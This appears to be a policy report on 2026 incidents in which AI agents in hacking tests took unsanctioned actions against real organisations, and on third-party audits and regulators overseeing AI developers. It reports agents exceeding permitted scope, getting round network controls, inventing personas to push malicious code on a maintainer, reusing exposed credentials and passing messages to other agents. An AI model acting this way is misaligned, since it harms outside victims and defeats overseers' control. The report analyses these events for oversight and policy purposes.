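AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents needed the connection to download tools, and that staff wanted to test them under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. The sandbox separating the agents from AISI's other systems held, and AISI found no attempt to break out of it. But the only protection for everyone else on the internet was that the agents were supposed to limit their attacks to the simulated network.

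AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one such action. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

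In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and only because a person was vigilant.

Some agents also left public messages and accounts for other agents to use, and later agents found them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in the open. At OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks had already pooled what they knew through the package service. In both places the testers had treated the runs as separate, but the agents could all write where other agents could read.

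AISI blames several of its own choices. It had not told the agents what they were allowed to do with the internet connection. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task was impossible without going out of bounds, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. The evaluation started four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test.

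General security monitoring caught the activity on July 28, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. Such monitoring might have caught the agents up to three days sooner. AISI has since said that staff will have to justify internet access case by case, and on October 1 it published an update on its security changes and the work still to do.

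### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table shows how long it took before anyone noticed the intrusion or unsanctioned activity. For Hugging Face, it also shows how long OpenAI took to recognise its own role.

| Case | Boundary the testers assumed | Kind of failure | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | No internet access except through controlled services | Defeated | Hugging Face | Two to five days; nine days for OpenAI |
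| Anthropic's first three incidents | A simulation with no internet access | Misconfigured | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | A simulation with no internet access | Misconfigured | Anthropic, compiling files for METR | About seven months |
| OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | An environment closed to the internet | Misconfigured | In OpenAI's case, Irregular told the developer | OpenAI gives no start date |
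| AISI's July runs | Agents would attack only the simulated network | Never closed | AISI's general security monitoring | Up to three days |

In the cases where the first observer is known, a live monitoring system was never the first to notice the breach. Both of Anthropic's long delays in detection came from tests that everyone believed were cut off from the internet. A tester who is sure that a model can't reach the internet has little reason to search its transcripts for break-ins, so the mistake that left the test open also made detection less likely.

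### Why there is no failure rate

These cases can't be used to estimate how often a closed sandbox fails. Anthropic's figure is six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total covers runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of those took place behind a boundary that worked. Its search had also missed a batch. AISI's figure is 10 runs out of 122, or about 8%, but it measures how often agents misbehaved on one difficult task when the internet was already open. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000 because they measure different things.

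Only the Hugging Face case involved models getting past a boundary that somebody had tried to close. OpenAI's network controls did block one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on July 9, before the agent found a way around them. In the Irregular cases, people left the sandbox open without realising it, so those cases provide very little evidence about whether the same models could have escaped from a closed one.

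The known cases are also only those that somebody looked for, found and disclosed. A developer that has never searched its transcripts has no cases to report, and sandboxes that hold go unreported. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered his question about how many times its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

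Most of the models were also running without their normal safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software of a public product. Ordinary users should therefore see far less of this behaviour. The finding is less reassuring for the company in the two-month case, which wants its model to hack and would probably have to switch off some of the same safeguards.

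Testers can compare models more fairly in simulations because they can put each model in the same situation without endangering anyone. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This result indicates what a model will try to do, but it doesn't show whether a sandbox would stop it.

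## How third-party monitoring works and what it misses

An outside assessor can give the public a second account of events such as the warnings inside OpenAI in May and June, but only if the developer gives them access to the relevant models, records and people. The assessor then has to turn that access into evidence, reach a judgement, and be free to publish enough of it for other people to use. A problem at an early step affects every later one. For example, even an independent expert can't judge logs they never see.

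### The case for outside audit

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They don't think more openness would solve this on its own, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors already deal with this problem by examining a company's private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can rely on without seeing the records. Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to do the same for AI, so that the public doesn't have to depend entirely on governments having enough experts and moving fast enough. They also expect businesses and investors to invest in AI more confidently once someone has checked the safeguards.

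In January 2026, most outside assessments reportedly relied on publicly available information and products. Such assessments can't show whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Developers that gave assessors more access did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Outside testers also often received the finished model only shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, says no test at that stage could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals nothing about how well the company monitors internal use of the model, and a model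 may behave differently if it recognises the test.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). AAL-1, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier developers, was the best practice when they wrote. At this level the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

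They call the top two levels infeasible for now because the necessary technologies and processes are immature. They want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research into making such audits workable and affordable, and they want the leading developers to start trying them.

AAL-4 is hard because, to rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the records are complete and unaltered, and that no undisclosed copy of the model is running somewhere else. When OpenAI tried to shut down every version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it missed one at first. Finding every version would be much harder for an auditor if the company wanted to hide one.

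### What assessors were able to see in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

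METR's later work at Anthropic shows what inside access can add. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace had barely changed. METR could also see the scores of unreleased models, which made that argument much harder to defend.

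Interviews and staff polls gave METR weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had itself criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

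From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each organization sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

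In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, each with a different job:

- Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It has also preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitors again.
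- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work, will help monitor and debug training runs.

On September 18, Anthropic instead announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. The deal isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic said it would announce other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers.

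The table compares the terms that the companies, assessors and press have described.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Payment | Staff interviews | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Best internal models, raw reasoning, information on use and monitoring | One-month assessment window | None | Staff helped with the process; METR's summary mentions no interviews | Companies could redact their own information, but not veto the report |
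| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code and documents | Three weeks | METR takes none | Some technical staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal test scores and training information | 11 weeks | None | Yes | METR reached its own conclusions; Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | Four months | Not given in press accounts | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
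| METR at OpenAI, November terms | Samples from one training run and its monitoring records | First phase covers one run | None | Within "agreed access" | Public reporting planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Six weeks | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Transluce controls the text; nothing on internal-only models |
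| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not given in press accounts | Not given in press accounts | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Will publish findings as work progresses |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | Anthropic pays directly | Yes | No settled standard |

Anthropic's terms look generous but are the least specific. Anthropic has described what embedded evaluators should be able to do and acknowledges that many details are unsettled, whereas OpenAI's assessors have described what they can't see or publish.

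### Altman's pledge and the November terms

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The agreements announced on November 16 offered less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is one of the four assessors, so it has little reason to exaggerate the limits.

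Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object especially to the restrictions on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to speak to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee couldn't warn Apollo about a manager without the company's knowledge.

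The other complaints are about OpenAI's control over the assessments. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI can often approve members of the assessment teams, and that it set different terms for each organisation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. For this kind of assessment, METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

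OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can ask the company for a formal statement about things they learn informally. An OpenAI employee said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

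The two sides also disagree about how much Apollo will see. In December Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an Arabic news report, quoted Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of a single model's training. An OpenAI technical employee answered that this part was the complete training history of a frontier model called GPT-Next. If so, Apollo may have plenty of material on that model but no access to other models' training. Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. OpenAI's chief financial officer responded on December 3 by reaffirming the company's commitment to safety.

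Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the assessors get selected access rather than the access an employee has. OpenAI's reasons may still justify starting small, particularly as nobody had run such a programme before. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord and, Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention the pledge.

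### Dependence on the client

An assessor that wants to work with a company again has a reason to avoid displeasing it, and METR is unusually frank about this. It let the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* withdraw silently before they had approved the release of any of their information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but its report doesn't identify which company has the weakest safeguards.

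METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and tokens (credits for running their models). Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs a company's permission for access, and the company can decline to invite it again.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out basic conditions for independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should have full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on its findings. The letter doesn't forbid ordinary fees, so Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture doesn't automatically breach it, but other business between the two firms could. Anthropic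 and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, which gives Accenture a strong interest in maintaining the relationship.

There is a similar doubt about Goodfire's independence. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire is still an odd choice to audit OpenAI, which might try to buy it again.

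Refusing payment does not end arguments about independence either. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and its published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of its independence. In May METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report that dealt with AI speeding up research, and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

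### Scope that the developer chooses

An assessor can be accurate about everything it examines and still miss the main problem. The Hugging Face investigation, for instance, did not cover the earlier warnings. The November agreements also limit what assessors examine. Apollo's agreement limits it to agreed claims, particular models and set periods.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which the assessor then tries to verify or falsify. The advantage is that the developer has to commit to claims that could turn out to be wrong. But this works badly if the developer also picks the claims. The company with the hacking model might claim that its sandbox blocks all outbound traffic, and an assessor might correctly confirm this without anyone checking whether six engineers share the password that opens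 the sandbox.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should set their own criteria and be able to widen the scope as issues emerge. Transluce has a weaker version of this. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

### Redaction

Assessors have gained more freedom to publish, but not steadily. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said the companies had no right to approve the publication and called this a meaningful improvement. The following month, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the July and August pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

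Sometimes readers can see a third-party monitor's conclusion but not the reasons for it. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

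Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious because METR was worried about that kind of acceleration. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the same secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was for the public's benefit.

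Apollo's terms deal with part of this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding looks bad, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

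Transluce faces a stricter limit because it cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model, and the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This limit matters because unreleased models did much of the damage in 2026. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceptive, outsiders would have to depend on the committee to act.

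### Findings that go stale

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, do new reviews after major releases or incidents, and use automated checks for things that change daily.

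Assessors in 2026 were much slower than that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on May 19, described the companies as they were up to March 16, about nine weeks earlier. METR expected agents' ability to sustain rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months. The METR and Redwood pilot assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21 or earlier, and the public summary appeared on October 22. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the tests.

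Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly. That would be a big improvement, but the model in the two-month case could have finished hacking before the first report appeared. The public could learn from a quarterly report that the company's monitors had been weak. Interrupting an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face would require live alerts to somebody who could stop the model. None of the 2026 arrangements is known to give an outside body that role. Goodfire may come closest, because it will monitor training runs, but its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

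### Too few experts

A handful of people did much of this work. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitors, and one METR employee had tested Anthropic's in March. Two METR employees and one person from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, with six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

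METR has assessed systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This gives it experience that no single developer has, but a blind spot in its methods could affect its findings at all four, much as Irregular's open test environment affected three of its clients. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each developer to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would help, provided the organisations don't all use the same methods or recruit from the same small group of researchers.

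Funding is growing faster than the supply of trained people. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, and Accenture's planned investment is far larger. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pool their expertise through consortia and subcontracting, and that the field set up an accreditation programme. They worry about the field growing too slowly, but also about it growing so quickly that inexperienced auditors reduce audits to box-ticking. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that accreditation could lead to capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

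### Leaks through the assessor

An assessor who can read a developer's secrets is another person who could leak them or have them stolen. The Straits Times reports that companies worry evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals, which is a reasonable concern when one assessor works for several competitors. The company with the hacking model would also have to worry about criminals, who might find it easier to steal logs from a small non-profit than from the company itself.

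METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. The incidents show that outside assessors can be targets, though they don't show that outside assessment is unsafe.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping material on the premises, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team under a restrictive confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. But an assessor who works from a summary has to trust whoever produced it. Escorted visits also make it harder for assessors to come across parts of the company that nobody had planned to show them.

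### What worked in Gujarat

The best test of how to make auditors more honest is a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher.

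The researchers randomly selected some plants for a different system, in which plants were randomly assigned auditors instead of choosing their own. The auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't reward a favourable report. Other technicians did back-checks, repeating the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

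Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false pass. The drop in pollution matters more than the truthful reporting, since audits are meant to change what the audited company does. But the researchers introduced the main reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

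Gujarat's auditors also had an easier thing to measure. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare readings, allowing for changes between visits, whereas two assessors could examine the same AI company and disagree in good faith about whether its agents might evade control. Back-checks would be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a sandbox can reach the internet or whether a monitor detects a planted test case. The plants also answered to a regulator that could punish them, while AI assessors mostly report to the developer and the public.

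AI assessment uses few of the Gujarat remedies. No outside body assigns assessors at random, and OpenAI and Anthropic both chose their own. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, but these would be a weaker protection than random assignment. METR and Transluce don't take direct payment from the companies they assess, but they depend on other funding, and no central pool pays for their assessments. Anthropic pays Accenture itself, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

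Paying evaluators for accuracy would probably be compatible with the AI Evaluator Forum's ban on payment that depends on findings, because the bonus would depend on whether a finding survived a check, regardless of what the finding was. Someone would have to do the checking, and Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. No such body exists for AI yet. METR plans to re-examine OpenAI's monitors, which may show whether the company's repairs worked, but no one is scheduled to check METR's work.

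## What outside enforcement can compel, and how fast

Unlike the regulator in Gujarat, the assessors who worked with AI developers in 2026 couldn't punish anyone. Public authorities have stronger powers, and in the second half of 2026 they began to use them on OpenAI and Anthropic.

An outside body might be able to publish what it knows, demand information, penalise the developer, or order the system stopped, but only the last two count as enforcement. Suppose the model in the two-month case gets out in week three and starts breaking into other companies' computers. Publication would warn those companies, and a demand for information might establish which machines the model had reached. A penalty would cost the developer money later. Only a stop order could end the attack, and it would have to take effect while the attack was still going on.

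### The European Commission

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, powers over the developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can't switch a model off itself, but it can fine a developer for ignoring a request to restrict one, for withholding information or access, or for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently. Article 101 caps the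 fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for using these powers. The Commission's evaluators can demand a model's weights, the machines that host it, and every level of access that employees have. They can also require the developer to turn off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. Altman promised something like this access in September, but OpenAI's November agreements didn't provide it. The Commission can also disclose information that a developer claims is confidential if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, although the developer has a week to object.

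When appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement should help keep the experts independent, but it could also count against some of the few organisations that have done this work.

Fines take time because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel or change the fine. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation sets no deadline for issuing this order, so it could take days or weeks.

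The Commission's response to the summer's incidents gives some idea of the usual pace of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On August 29 the Commission sent its first binding information requests to developers, asking about security, outside testing and monitoring. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

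The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on November 6. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. In early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January, while a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information.

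etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments for advanced models, because it doesn't intend to rely only on what developers tell it. This could make later inquiries faster, though the Commission would have to contain the models it tests.

### Models that never reach the market

The power to withdraw or recall a model suits products on sale, but a model that only the developer's staff use isn't on the market. It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers such a model at all (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

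Part of the case for coverage is that the EU AI Act treats a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. Recital 97 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says such models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

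However, Apollo Research quotes Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

A Commission official took a middle position, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission could punish the developer only after a sandbox failed, and might have no right to inspect it beforehand, when an inspection would do the most good. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

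The company in the two-month case could argue either way about whether the exemptions apply. Searching its own software for weaknesses looks like ordinary use, while helping engineers with research is closer to the exemptions. If the company called the whole project research, regulators would struggle to check that claim. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this as a circular problem, because regulators need information to know which internal systems to ask about but can get it only through oversight.

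State laws in the US are more explicit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026. Both required developers to give the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers had 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Only New York required developers to register, and only California protected whistleblowers. Neither law defined important terms such as "extensively", which helps determine what internal use is covered, or provided for independent verification of developers' reports. A proposed federal law would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but regulators could enforce the law only after a developer released a system.

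The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Even with its 72-hour reporting deadline, New York wouldn't have learned of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because the attack was over before OpenAI realised its agents were involved.

Two California bills concern the third parties that would check AI developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Such measures could improve audits, but they wouldn't stop an attack in progress.

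### The Accord and the American investigations

On September 29, President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to control and monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. Both report to a board committee. Because the Accord covers training, it applies in principle to models the public never sees.

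But the Accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An auditor working under the Accord has only the powers granted by its contract with the developer.

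A company can face legal consequences for misleading people about whether it is keeping a voluntary promise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that its promises about safety and security were deceptive and that its conduct was a public nuisance. His office says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

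Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. California could therefore obtain both monitoring and containment by court order, though a third party needn't do the monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it had already published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

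The state took four months to get to court. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month, and sued in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. It also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court had tested these claims when the state sued. If they are true, even a subpoena produced little information in the first two months.

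The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is at an earlier stage. In the summer it opened an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices by AI companies, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also planned to subpoena third parties, which could help it check the companies' answers.

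The table sets out who holds which powers.

| Authority or agreement | Publish | Demand information | Penalise | Stop | Systems used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Yes, including access to weights | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Can request withdrawal or order urgent measures | Disputed |
| California, under SB 53 | Limited, as risk summaries are confidential | Incident reports and quarterly summaries | Civil penalties through the courts | No dedicated power | Covered, with undefined terms |
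| New York, under the RAISE Act | Limited, as risk summaries are confidential | Incident reports and quarterly summaries | Civil penalties through the courts | No dedicated power | Covered, with undefined terms |
| California's attorney general, in the OpenAI suit | Yes, through court filings | Yes, by subpoena | $2,500 per violation, plus profits, if the state wins | Only through a court order | The suit is about internal testing |
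| FTC | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Yes, by formal demand | Possible | Only through an order | Covered if the practice is unfair or deceptive |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | Covered by a voluntary promise |

### When a fine changes what a company does

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analysed offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment they expect. Suppose p is the chance of a fine, F is its size and B is what a company saves by breaking the rule. If the company cares only about money, the fine changes its conduct when p × F is greater than B.

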